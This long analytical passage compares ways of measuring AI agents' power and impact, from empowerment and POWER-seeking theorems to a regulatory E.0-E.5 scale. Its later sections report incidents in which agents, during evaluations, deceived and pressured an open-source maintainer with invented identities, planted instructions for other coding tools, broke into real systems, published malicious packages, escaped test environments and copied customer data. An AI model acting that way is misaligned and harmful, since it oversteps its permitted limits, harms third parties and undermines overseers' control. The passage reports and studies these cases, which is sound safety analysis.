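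The investigator has to decide how finely to measure. A heater with a continuous dial would have infinite capacity if we could read the temperature perfectly, so *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) adds noise to the sensor. In the simplest case, the capacity is ½ log₂(1 + *P*/*N*), where *P* is the variance that the actions can produce at the sensor and *N* is the variance of the noise. If *P* is 15 times *N*, the heater's capacity is 2 bits. A thermometer with a seventeenth of the noise variance would raise that to 4 bits, even though the heater would be no stronger.

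### A lamp and a water supply

Suppose one agent can set a lamp to any of 256 colours, and another can only turn a town's water on or off. If we can tell all the colours apart, the first agent has log₂ 256 = 8 bits of empowerment and the second has 1 bit.

Bits measure how many alternatives an agent can choose between, but not how much those alternatives differ. A lamp with 256 colours scores 8 bits and a switch that turns the water on or off for ten thousand taps scores 1 bit, but hardly anyone would conclude that the lamp matters eight times as much as the water. The number of taps doesn't affect the switch's score because the taps all run or stop together, so once we know about one, we know about the rest. Increasing the lamp's colours from 256 to 65,536 doubles its score to 16 bits, even if nobody cares about the extra shades.

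Klyubin and colleagues accept that an agent gains empowerment from being able to produce a flash visible to its own eyes, whether or not the flash is useful. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) similarly describes empowerment as a measure of possibility, not of reward. To account for how important the outcomes are, we have to specify what somebody wants.

### Averaging over goals

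Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They represent a goal as a *reward function* *R*, which gives each state of the world a number. A reward one step later counts for *γ* times as much, where *γ* is between 0 and 1. Let *V*\*(*s*) be the total reward an agent can expect from state *s* if it acts in the best possible way for *R*. Then

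POWER(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*) ÷ *γ*) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)],

where E is the average over a chosen distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent has no control over where it starts, and the factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can move to any of *k* states and stay there gets the best of *k* numbers, which is *k*/(*k* + 1) on average. The lamp has a POWER of 256/257, or about 0.996, and the switch has 2/3. Averaging over goals has narrowed the gap between them, but the lamp still has more POWER because every state is equally likely to matter.

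Suppose we instead average over the townspeople's goals. Each resident values having water at 100 and having the lamp show their favourite colour at 1, and all colours are equally popular. If the water is off, the lamp's POWER is 1 and the switch's is just over 100, as we might hope. But if the water is already on, the lamp's POWER is 101 and the switch's is still just over 100, because POWER measures how well things could go from a given state, including benefits the agent didn't cause. To measure the difference an agent can make, we could subtract the worst result it could bring about from the best. That difference is 1 for the lamp and 100 for the switch, whether or not the water was already on.

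Weighting by goals therefore gives a sensible ranking, but someone has to choose the goals and their weights. A ship's captain who relies on the lamp for signals would not accept a value of 1 for its colour. The result of giving every state an independent random reward depends on how we divide up the states, so this method is less neutral than it looks. If we described the lamp only as lit or unlit, its POWER would fall to 2/3, the same as the switch's.

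Turner and colleagues prefer POWER to empowerment partly because empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of how many steps to look ahead. If a lift leaves the lobby for one of two floors at one step and has to return at the next, its empowerment is 1 bit after any odd number of steps and 0 after any even number, so it never converges as the number of steps grows. POWER weights all future steps using a discount factor, *γ*, although *γ* is also a choice.

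### When most goals favour keeping options open

Turner and colleagues' main theorem is about which goals make it best to keep options open. It applies to an agent that acts optimally to maximize its long-run average reward in an environment with a finite number of states. The agent's long-run options are the patterns in which it could keep visiting states forever, such as staying in one place.

Suppose one set of long-run options contains a copy of another, meaning that swapping the labels of some states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one. Suppose also that no other option that could be best for some goal shares any states with these two sets. According to the theorem, if we shuffle any reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

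For example, suppose an agent can end up shut down, in room A, or in room B, and the rewards 1, 2 and 3 are assigned to these outcomes, one to each. Shutdown is best in two of the six possible assignments, and a room is best in the other four. The proof works by swapping shutdown's reward with room A's in every assignment where shutdown has the highest reward. Staying on is then best, and no two of the original assignments produce the same new one.

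*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) strengthens the 2019 result for a small environment where the agent can end up shut down or in any of three other states. It shows that avoiding shutdown is best for at least three quarters of the shuffled versions of every reward function, up from at least half.

The theorem is a good answer to the view that a machine would seek power only if it had human-like instincts, because the tendency comes from the layout of the environment and the proof assumes nothing about psychology. The theorem is much weaker evidence about systems that people train. Turner and colleagues warn that learned policies are rarely optimal, that many real tasks hide part of the state from the agent, and that their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. Designers also choose rewards instead of shuffling them, so the fraction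 of shuffled rewards that favor power is not the probability that a trained system will seek it. And a trained system may not pursue its reward at all. The CoinRun program was rewarded in training for getting coins, but it later ran past the coin to the end of the level. To forecast what training will produce, we would have to know which policies it tends to find, and we can't learn that by counting reward functions.

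Even an optimal agent may choose a path with less POWER. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where one path leads to three possible destinations and another leads more directly to two of them. With random rewards, the first path has a POWER of 3/4 and the second 2/3, but the second is the better choice for two thirds of goals, because the best destination is usually one of its two.

POWER also counts policies that the agent could never find. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, so POWER treats anyone who can buy a ticket as able to win. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version, which uses the best policy the agent knows of instead of the best possible one. In their example, there are five final states, but to reach either of two of them the agent must find one particular action among an astronomical number. If rewards are again random numbers between 0 and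 1, an agent that knows nothing about the environment scores 1/2, one that can find three of the states scores 3/4, and one that can find all five scores 5/6. The original POWER is 5/6 in all three cases.

### How much people can achieve

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, also measure power by attainable goals, but the power belongs to people and the purpose is to give a robot an objective. The robot doesn't try to guess what anyone wants. It considers many goals that a person might have, each of them an event that may or may not come about, and estimates the probability *V*(*g*) that the person would attain goal *g* if they had it. The person's power in bits is

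*W* = log₂ Σ *V*(*g*)^*ζ*,

where the sum runs over all the possible goals. If a person can choose any of *k* goals and be certain of attaining it, their power is log₂ *k*.

When *ζ* is greater than 1, the formula favours reliability. If *ζ* is 2, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes of probability 1/2 each, has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits. Power can be negative when a person has very little control.

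To allow for human limits, the robot assumes in its estimates that people act partly from habit and partly by imperfect calculation. It also assumes that they expect the worst from a robot that has made no commitments. The robot can therefore increase people's power by labelling its buttons or promising to respond to spoken commands in a certain way, which lets people predict its behaviour and plan around it. The measure concerns capacity, since it covers goals that a person may never adopt, but that capacity depends on the person's fallibility, the people around them and the particular robot.

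Heitzig and Potham prove that power is at least as great as empowerment in a simple one-step setting where the person is perfectly rational, *ζ* = 1, and every outcome counts as a goal. For the button whose result flips 10% of the time, power is log₂(0.9 + 0.9) = 0.85 bits and empowerment is 0.53 bits.

If we count each colour and each state of the water supply as a goal, the lamp again gives its user 8 bits and the switch gives its user 1. Every goal has the same weight, so these figures don't reflect importance. The formula can capture importance if we also apply it to everyone else's power. Suppose that each of ten thousand residents can reliably attain sixteen goals with water and two without it. Turning off the water reduces each resident's power from 4 bits to 1, while changing the lamp's colour doesn't affect it. Ranking the two agents this way requires a good model of what people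 can do without water, but nobody has to put a value on water itself.

If Heitzig and Potham simply added up people's bits, a robot could make a few people very powerful at the expense of the rest. In one version of their objective, each person instead contributes a penalty of 1 ÷ 2^*W*, where *W* is that person's power in bits. Cutting someone from sixteen goals to eight raises the penalty from 1/16 to 1/8, while cutting someone from two goals to one raises it from 1/2 to 1. Both people lose one bit, but the second loss counts eight times as much.

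A robot that pursued such a measure too hard could still do harm. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) concedes that its measures will almost certainly miss some important aspects of power, and that maximizing them fully might push those aspects into a bad state. Its robot therefore prefers actions with higher scores but does not always take the highest-scoring one.

### How much the agent is open to influence

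Information also flows the other way, from what an agent observes to what it does. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, call the amount of this flow *plasticity*. An agent that always does the same thing has no plasticity, and neither does a heater on a timer, because it switches on and off regardless of the temperature.

To separate the two directions, they build on *directed information*. For actions *A* and observations *O* over *n* steps,

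*I*(*A* → *O*) = Σ *I*(*A*₁, …, *A*ᵢ; *O*ᵢ | *O*₁, …, *O*ᵢ₋₁).

This measure adds up, over every step, what the actions so far reveal about the next observation beyond what earlier observations revealed. Plasticity is the same kind of sum with actions and observations swapped. Abel and colleagues extend the definition to any two stretches of time, so we could measure, for example, how much an agent's first hundred observations shape its next ten actions.

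"Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment" proves that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and that the agent's empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. The result follows from treating the environment as another system that receives and sends signals. If Alice and Bob play poker and each is the other's environment, then Alice's empowerment, her capacity to influence Bob, equals Bob's plasticity, his capacity to be influenced by her. An agent therefore has no empowerment in an environment that doesn't respond to its actions.

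Abel and colleagues also prove that the sum of an agent's empowerment and plasticity over the same stretches of time can't exceed a limit set by the length of those stretches and the numbers of possible actions and observations. The information shared by the actions and observations is the sum of the flows in both directions, so if one flow reaches the limit, the other must be zero. They illustrate this with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end, the lever does nothing and the light comes on at random, so the mouse can learn from the light but can't control it. At the other end, the lever determines whether the light is on, so the mouse learns nothing new from seeing it.

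These definitions can measure either capacity or its exercise. Taking the maximum over all agents that could be in a given position measures capacity, as in Klyubin and colleagues' original version of empowerment. *Empowerment* (2013), a later introduction to the subject, uses the term in the same sense and stresses that the calculation covers what an agent could do, not what it does. The limit on the sum, however, applies to a particular agent in a particular environment, so it concerns how much influence is actually exerted.

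Measured in this second way, a perfectly predictable agent has no empowerment. A thermostat that always turns on the heater below 18 °C scores zero, because its actions add no information for anyone who has seen its readings. Yet the room would be cold without it, so an observed flow of information is an unreliable guide to an agent's influence. Abel and colleagues note the reverse case, that a deterministic environment gives every agent zero plasticity.

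### Estimates for language-model agents

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) applies a measure of exercise to AI agents that read and write text. The measure, *effective empowerment*, is the mutual information between an agent's action and a later state, given the current state, averaged over the states the agent visits. It uses the agent's actual policy instead of maximizing over actions, so an agent that always did the same thing in a given state would score zero, like the thermostat. Song and colleagues set varied tasks to draw out varied behaviour, so a score partly reflects the range of tasks.

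The estimate is difficult to make from text because many sentences can describe the same state. Song and colleagues' method, EELMA, converts each description into a list of numbers so that descriptions with the same meaning get similar lists. It then trains a neural network to distinguish what happened later in a run from samples taken from other runs. The estimate is how much better the network does when it also receives the agent's action.

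Song and colleagues first tested EELMA on two puzzles for which they could calculate effective empowerment directly. In one, the agent moved around a small grid with boxes in it. In the other, the Tower of Hanoi, it moved disks between three rods. EELMA's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the direct calculations, where 1 would mean identical rankings. When the researchers stopped the agents from reasoning in writing before each move, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. They also compared effective empowerment with the true channel capacity, which measures the influence available to the agent. With more boxes or disks, the agents used a smaller share of that influence and earned lower rewards.

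On WebArena, a set of simulated websites, they tested four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3. Effective empowerment correlated strongly with the agents' rewards on three of the four sites (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94) but was unrelated to them on a shopping site, where the tasks also required reasoning about prices. Across all four sites, the correlation was only 0.39. On a customer-service test, effective empowerment ranked three sizes of the model Qwen2.5 correctly for airline tasks, at 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 bits, though three models would be ranked correctly by chance one time in six.

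Two of the failures are informative. On retail tasks in the customer-service test, where every model failed at least 93% of the time, EELMA gave the smaller models higher scores. They invented many invalid commands, which produced many different error messages, and EELMA counted the variety as influence. As with the lamp, the results were distinguishable but didn't matter. On WebArena's imitation of Reddit, Qwen did badly at its tasks but had a fairly high score because it left the simulation for real websites in 40% of its runs. Song and colleagues regard the score as inflated, which is fair if it is meant to predict task success. But reaching the real internet is important evidence of what an agent can affect.

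Song and colleagues also tested whether the measure could identify important moments. They hid a username and password on a page of a simulated shop's website and had agents find them before starting work. GPT-4o with a short memory logged in on 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.09. True mutual information is never negative, so the second figure is an approximation error. Most of the evidence comes from the password, since the difference for usernames alone was not statistically significant.

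The researchers hope to use such scores to notice when an agent gains access to something, without listing the dangerous actions in advance. But they acknowledge that the measure misses influence on other agents' beliefs and decisions. A low score also doesn't show that an agent can do little, because the agent may have had no reason to use its abilities. Grading AI agents by an empowerment threshold would therefore require estimating capacity, which Song and colleagues calculated only for the puzzles.

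## Classifying AI systems by what they can affect

People have to decide now how closely to supervise agents that write code and handle money, without waiting for exact estimates of what those agents could do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer a scale for this, from E.0 to E.5, that requires judgement instead of calculation. They want regulators to be able to match safeguards to risk, without needlessly burdening weak systems or failing to scrutinize powerful ones.

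### The scale from E.0 to E.5

An agent's rating depends on how much it can change in its environment and on how much that environment matters to human life and well-being. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish four levels of causal impact:

- *Observation only*: the agent can observe its environment but can't change it.
- *Minor* or *constrained* impact: the agent has few actions, or its actions do little. The effects are usually local and temporary.
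- *Intermediate* impact: the agent can make substantial, lasting changes to several parts of its environment, and sometimes leaves it in a new stable state that would not have come about otherwise.
- *Comprehensive* impact: the agent can reshape its environment in many respects and comes close to controlling it fully.

They also distinguish three kinds of environment:

- *Simulated*: the agent works inside strict boundaries, and someone can often reset the system.
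- *Mediated*: the agent affects the outside world only through people, who interpret its output and decide what to do.
- *Physical*: the agent acts on tangible objects with no person in between. The changes persist and may be irreversible.

The rating comes from combining the two:

| Level of impact | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |
| Intermediate | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
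| Constrained | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Observation only | E.0 | E.0 | E.0 |

Above the bottom row, one step up in impact raises the rating as much as one step to the right. A constrained agent in a physical environment therefore gets the same rating as an intermediate agent in a mediated one. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cite this as a sign that the environment can amplify even limited capabilities. Their examples of E.5 are fully autonomous humanoid robots and systems that control critical infrastructure.

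They rate four systems on efficacy and on their three other properties, each from 0 to 5:

| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

ChatGPT-3.5 can influence what people think and decide, but it can't do anything online by itself. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, also works mainly through people, but with tools it can operate a browser and send commands to other software. The Waymo car drives in real traffic, where its actions are hard to reverse and affect passengers and other drivers. These systems are old by late-2026 standards, but their ratings show how Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mean the scale to work.

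AlphaGo's rating is the most open to question. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say it has completely mastered its domain, yet they put it in the constrained row because it can't change the rules of Go and affects only the result of a game. If the outcome of interest is who wins, its impact looks comprehensive, which would raise it to E.3, the same level as Claude. That would be a strange rating for a program confined to a board game. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say elsewhere that agents in fully contained environments may need only basic controls, but E.3 also covers machines that can injure people. The ratings in the simulated column therefore seem to rise too quickly as impact increases.

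### Directness of impact and kinds of agent

An earlier paper, *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023), lists four characteristics that tend to make a system more agentic, especially in combination. One is *directness of impact*, the degree to which a system's actions affect the world without a person mediating or intervening. The others are goal-directedness, long-term planning and *underspecification*, the degree to which a system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do it.

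The paper's example is a literature review. With a search engine, the user types queries, reads papers and writes the text. A more agentic system would need only the topic. Both approaches may produce the same document, so how directly a system acts does not measure how much it changes.

Chan and colleagues say that autonomy corresponds most closely to directness, and that many factory robots are highly autonomous. But they deny that these robots have agency, because the robots affect only the product they are making. By their definition, the robot's impact on the product is completely direct but lacks breadth. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels of impact measure that breadth. On their matrix, the robot would probably be a constrained agent in a physical environment (E.3).

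*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025; working paper, updated July 2026) describes each agent by the degree to which it has seven capacities, rather than placing all agents on a single scale. The capacities are representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. Expectation means assigning expected values to the available behaviours, and autonomy means exercising the other six without outside control. A sponge larva that swims towards light and a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of a room both have some of these capacities to a low degree.

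None of the seven capacities measures an agent's effects on the world, so a brilliant planner with no tools would score well on most of them. But Chai and Railton do sort agents by how they act. *Embodied* agents, such as robots and self-driving cars, take physical actions. *Perceptual* agents perceive the physical world but act mainly through digital channels, such as smart glasses that guide a wearer who does the physical work. *Digital* agents perceive and act within software, websites and other digital systems. Chai and Railton count digital agents among the most commercially mature kinds of AI agent, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have no column for them.

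### Acting on live software and money

An agent that can transfer a company's money or change the software behind its website without approval doesn't fit neatly into any of the three environment categories. Its environment isn't simulated, because nobody can reset it, and it isn't mediated, because no person comes between the agent and the effect. It also isn't physical by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definition, because the agent handles no tangible objects. An assessor could rate such an agent with intermediate impact E.2, E.3 or E.4, depending on which category they stretched to include it.

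This gap is awkward because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own examples include an AI adviser that executes trades. When they rate Claude with tools, they describe its environment as primarily mediated and add that it also uses software more directly. That is a reasonable compromise for a system that mostly talks to people, but it doesn't show how to classify one that mainly makes payments.

They also name three features that distinguish environments: whether changes persist, whether someone can reverse them, and what they mean for others. None of these requires tangible objects. A payment that nobody can recall has all three, much as a car crash does. The columns run this question of consequences together with the question of whether a person decides:

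| | A person decides | No person decides |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to reset** | A program suggests moves to someone playing a practice game | AlphaGo plays a game |
| **Hard to undo** | An adviser recommends trades | An adviser executes trades; a Waymo car drives |

The label "physical" covers the car but not the trades, although both belong in the same category. Asking the two questions separately would make it possible to classify both.

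Kasirzadeh and Gabriel anticipate some of these objections. They call the matrix initial guidance, apply it only as a rough judgement made in advance, and suggest that assessors may need to change the relative weights of the three environments. They also mention adding speed, scale and reversibility, and want industry, safety researchers and governance bodies to help refine the scale. These are good replies to complaints about the weights, but the payment agent needs a category the matrix lacks. Reversibility would be a sensible place to start.

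### Cutting empowerment at 0.33 and 0.67

An assessor also has to decide which row an agent belongs in, and "substantial" and "limited" leave a lot of room for disagreement. In a footnote, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest using empowerment, the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what it later senses. They write it as *η*, treat it as a number from 0 to 1, and draw the lines as follows:

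- near 0: observation only;
- above 0 and below 0.33: constrained;
- from 0.33 to below 0.67: intermediate;
- from 0.67 to 1: comprehensive.

But Klyubin and colleagues measure empowerment in bits, and its value can be far greater than 1. If we applied these thresholds to raw bits, a button whose result flips 10% of the time would have intermediate impact, at 0.53 bits. A reliable light switch would have comprehensive impact, at 1 bit, and the lamp with 256 colours, at 8 bits, would exceed the scale's maximum.

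To get a score from 0 to 1, we have to divide by a maximum, and the score depends on which maximum we choose. We could divide by the most information the agent's actions could carry, which is the logarithm of the number of actions. The light switch then scores 1 ÷ 1 and the lamp 8 ÷ 8. This ratio measures reliability, because any agent whose actions all have distinct, certain results scores 1, however trivial those results are.

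Alternatively, we could divide by the number of bits needed to describe the environment. Suppose the environment consists of the lamp and a town's water supply, which is either on or off. This environment has 256 × 2 = 512 states, or 9 bits. An agent that controls only the lamp scores 8 ÷ 9 = 0.89, which is comprehensive, and one that controls only the water scores 1 ÷ 9 = 0.11, which is constrained. If we described the town in more detail, both scores would shrink towards zero, even though each agent could still do exactly what it could before.

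Dividing a logarithmic scale into thirds also lets an agent reach the higher levels with an oddly small share of the states. In the same environment, an agent that can reliably choose among 8 of the 512 states has 3 bits, a third of the total, so it reaches the intermediate level with less than 2% of the states. It would need only 66 states, about 13%, to count as comprehensive.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make the suggestion conditionally, as one way to measure an agent's control, and say choosing and validating metrics remains a significant undertaking. The matrix does not depend on the thresholds. But assessors who used the thresholds would first need to agree on the maximum, and would still need another way to account for the outcomes' value.

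### Effects through people

For any given level of impact, the matrix ranks an agent that works through people one level below an agent that acts physically. Effects through people do not always rank lower, since comprehensive impact in a mediated environment (E.4) outranks constrained impact in a physical one (E.3). The lower ranking makes sense because a person can refuse, but an assessor can end up counting the same refusals twice. The greenhouse controller's message raises the chance of watering from 20% to 70%, and those figures already include the days when the gardener ignores it. If an assessor gives the controller a lower level of impact because the gardener sometimes refuses, then moves it one column to the left for the same reason, the controller drops two steps instead of one.

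People are also a weaker check on a system's effects than the discount suggests. Chan and colleagues cite a 2016 finding by Robinette and colleagues that people in an emergency would follow a robot into further danger.

The best recent evidence on how far an AI system can affect people by conversation alone is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI system or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic.

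In the first experiment, the AI systems shifted opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary online workers did, 5.6 points further than the best performers in a persuasion tournament, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and stood to win up to £1,000. After coaching in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them, they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

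The AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion well, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

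In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking with the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and talking with a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence. The AI's effect is therefore 14.7 pence if the alternative is a canvasser rather than no appeal.

Much of this effect fades. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. After a median of ten months, the AI's effect on the opinions of those who responded had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the charity appeal, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

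These AI systems had influence but no control, and they affected outcomes only through other people's decisions. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale they belong in the mediated column, and probably in the constrained row, because the intermediate row requires lasting impact. That would make them E.2, the same rating as ChatGPT-3.5, so their rating would not show that an AI system had become more persuasive than the experts.

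E.2 is also lower than the rating a robot vacuum cleaner would probably get, which is E.3 because it makes small, local changes to a physical room. Yet the vacuum cleans only one home, while a chatbot may talk to millions of people. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recognize that building an agent into a service with hundreds of millions of users would raise its efficacy dramatically, but their matrix has no separate entry for reach. An assessor could move the chatbot to a higher row, though the rows describe how much changes and for how long, not how many copies of the agent are running.

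We shouldn't take reach for granted either. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their participants were paid volunteers who typically spent about 14 minutes on a conversation, which is hard to reproduce elsewhere. The human experts were strangers to the participants, so a friend or family doctor might do better. The donations were small, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

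The matrix also doesn't account for what the agent knows about the person. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel include perception in their definition of efficacy, but an agent gets no higher rating for being able to adapt to its listener. It is unclear whether it should. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes conflicting findings. Matz and colleagues found that messages tailored to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, while an earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues found only small effects. The two groups may have meant different things by tailoring.

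### The maintainer who refused

In those experiments, researchers instructed the AI to persuade. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found agents that used persuasion without being told to. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

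In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure the project's human maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, although a few of the other actions had limited effects.

The agent could not ensure that its code was accepted, because the maintainer could reject it. But a single approval would have put the code into software that other people use, so the potential effect was large even though the chance of success was small. The term "mediated" covers this case as well as one where thousands of people would each have to agree, and it applies whether the reviewer is careful or careless. AISI observes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

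The agent also left instructions for other people's automated coding tools to pick up. If a tool had followed them, the effect would have been indirect without any human decision, a case that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definition of a mediated environment doesn't allow for. Another agent left public messages offering to collaborate with agents working on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. An assessor who rates agents one at a time will miss what several can do together. Chai and Railton likewise warn that interactions between agents can produce effects that tests of single agents don't reveal.

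The counts are a poor measure of what the models were able to do. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from one of its 35 runs, and the rest came from nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. But AISI explains that the 19 actions came mainly from one sustained effort by one agent and were not separate incidents. The setting was also unusual, because AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block misuse, in order to see the models' full capability. No agent tried to break out of its test environment.

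According to AISI, the agents acted as they did to finish a hard exercise. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but agents sometimes behaved this way even with correct instructions. Nobody had told them not to use the internet like this or not to deceive people. The deception and the pressure on the maintainer were therefore means to the task, in the sense of the earlier discussion of incentives, rather than accidental by-products. An efficacy rating can't show whether an effect was a means or a by-product, and it doesn't need to, since Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate goals separately. According to the technical report, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, it is uncertain whether the agent knew that the maintainer was a real person.

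### When the test environment is not what its designers think

To choose a column, an assessor has to know what environment the agent is in. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the people responsible were wrong about this. The exercises were supposed to run in a simulation, and the models were told in the prompt that they had no internet access. They did have it, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorized access to real systems, at three organizations in all.

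An assessor working from the design would have put these agents in the simulated column, where the highest rating is E.3, but they were acting on live systems with no person in between. In Cartesian frame terms, the designers had excluded every column of the table in which the connection was open, and their conclusions about what the agents could affect held only under that assumption. The earliest incident dates from April, but Anthropic did not find any of them until late July, and the two organizations it had been able to reach had not noticed anything.

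The three models behaved differently. In four runs against the same company, Claude Opus 4.7 gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. It eventually wrote in its reasoning that the company's system was real, but carried on. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. One of them belonged to a security company that the model had not targeted and did not know existed. An unreleased research model broke into one company's application but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

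In the security company's case, the effect was neither intended nor known, as when a person turns on a light and unknowingly alerts a burglar. The scale rightly counts such effects, but it leaves out the role of information. To follow a policy of attacking only simulated targets, an agent must be able to tell them from real ones, and the prompt made that harder by giving the models false information. The research model eventually worked out which kind of target it had and stopped. The same tools and network can therefore lead to different effects depending on what the agent can find out about its situation.

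Anthropic attributes the incidents more to failures in the test set-up and operations than to a failure of the models' alignment, because the models were doing what the exercise asked and mostly believed that everything they encountered was part of it. It concedes that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever the model believed. It maintains that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked these actions. It notes that the newest model behaved best, but cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. This is a developer's account of its own systems, though Anthropic was in talks with METR, an independent evaluation organization, about an outside review.

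Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That figure is not very reassuring, because the chance of an incident given an open internet connection may have been far higher. Anthropic reviewed every run in which a model could have obtained internet access, and doesn't report in how many the connection was actually open.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel can reply that they never meant a rating to be permanent, since they stress that an agent's profile changes with its tools and deployment and recommend regular reappraisal. In Anthropic's case, reappraisal would have helped only if someone had checked the connection. They also mention researchers' concern that capable agents may escape from confined environments. By Anthropic's account, OpenAI disclosed such an escape on 21 July 2026, when several of its models broke out of an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a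 platform for AI models and data. Anthropic's designers were mistaken about the environment from the start, whereas OpenAI's models moved from one environment to another. Because an agent can partly affect which environment it is in, an assessor can't fill in the environment column before considering the agent's abilities. The assessor could give two ratings, one for the intended environment and one for the case in which containment fails.

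### Whether an observer has any efficacy

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that an entity unable to interact with and influence an environment is not an agent, yet they describe the observation-only row of their matrix, E.0, as containing AI agents. Taken literally, these statements contradict each other. They avoid this problem in their scale of goal complexity by explaining that an entity without goals is not an agent and that zero is the baseline. If we read E.0 as a baseline too, the contradiction disappears, and no agent has that rating.

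It is harder to say which *systems* belong at zero. Chai and Railton note that people don't usually regard image classifiers or AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, as agents, because these systems only predict and categorize. But if a scientist chooses an experiment because of a prediction, the system has affected the world through a person, which is what Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mean by a mediated environment. A camera system that alerts a guard also affects the world through a person, so zero fits only systems whose output nobody uses.

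Gathering information can also be harmful in itself. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026), a Hungarian news article that draws on reporting by BleepingComputer, describes a case from October 2026. A researcher was testing ARTEX, an AI tool that looks for security flaws, when it began operating outside its test environment and reached the systems of WorkOS, an American technology company. It copied customers' names and contact details, and parts of sales and support conversations. WorkOS dates the first confirmed access to 25 October. An employee noticed unusually heavy use of the system on 30 October, after the copying had finished.

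The researcher then came forward, called it an accident, and told WorkOS that the data had been deleted and never shared. WorkOS and an independent firm checked the technical evidence and confirmed that the tool was responsible. The company says the incident affected only its sales and support systems. How the tool got out of its test environment is not public, and Origo cautions that the case doesn't show an AI forming goals of its own.

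Nothing in that account suggests that the tool altered WorkOS's data. Judged by what it changed in the company's records, it had no impact, although most customers would say it did. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel could fairly answer that the tool did more than observe, because it sent requests and left a copy of the data somewhere else. But their rows grade impact by how much an agent alters its environment and for how long, which is little help in grading a change in who has a piece of information.

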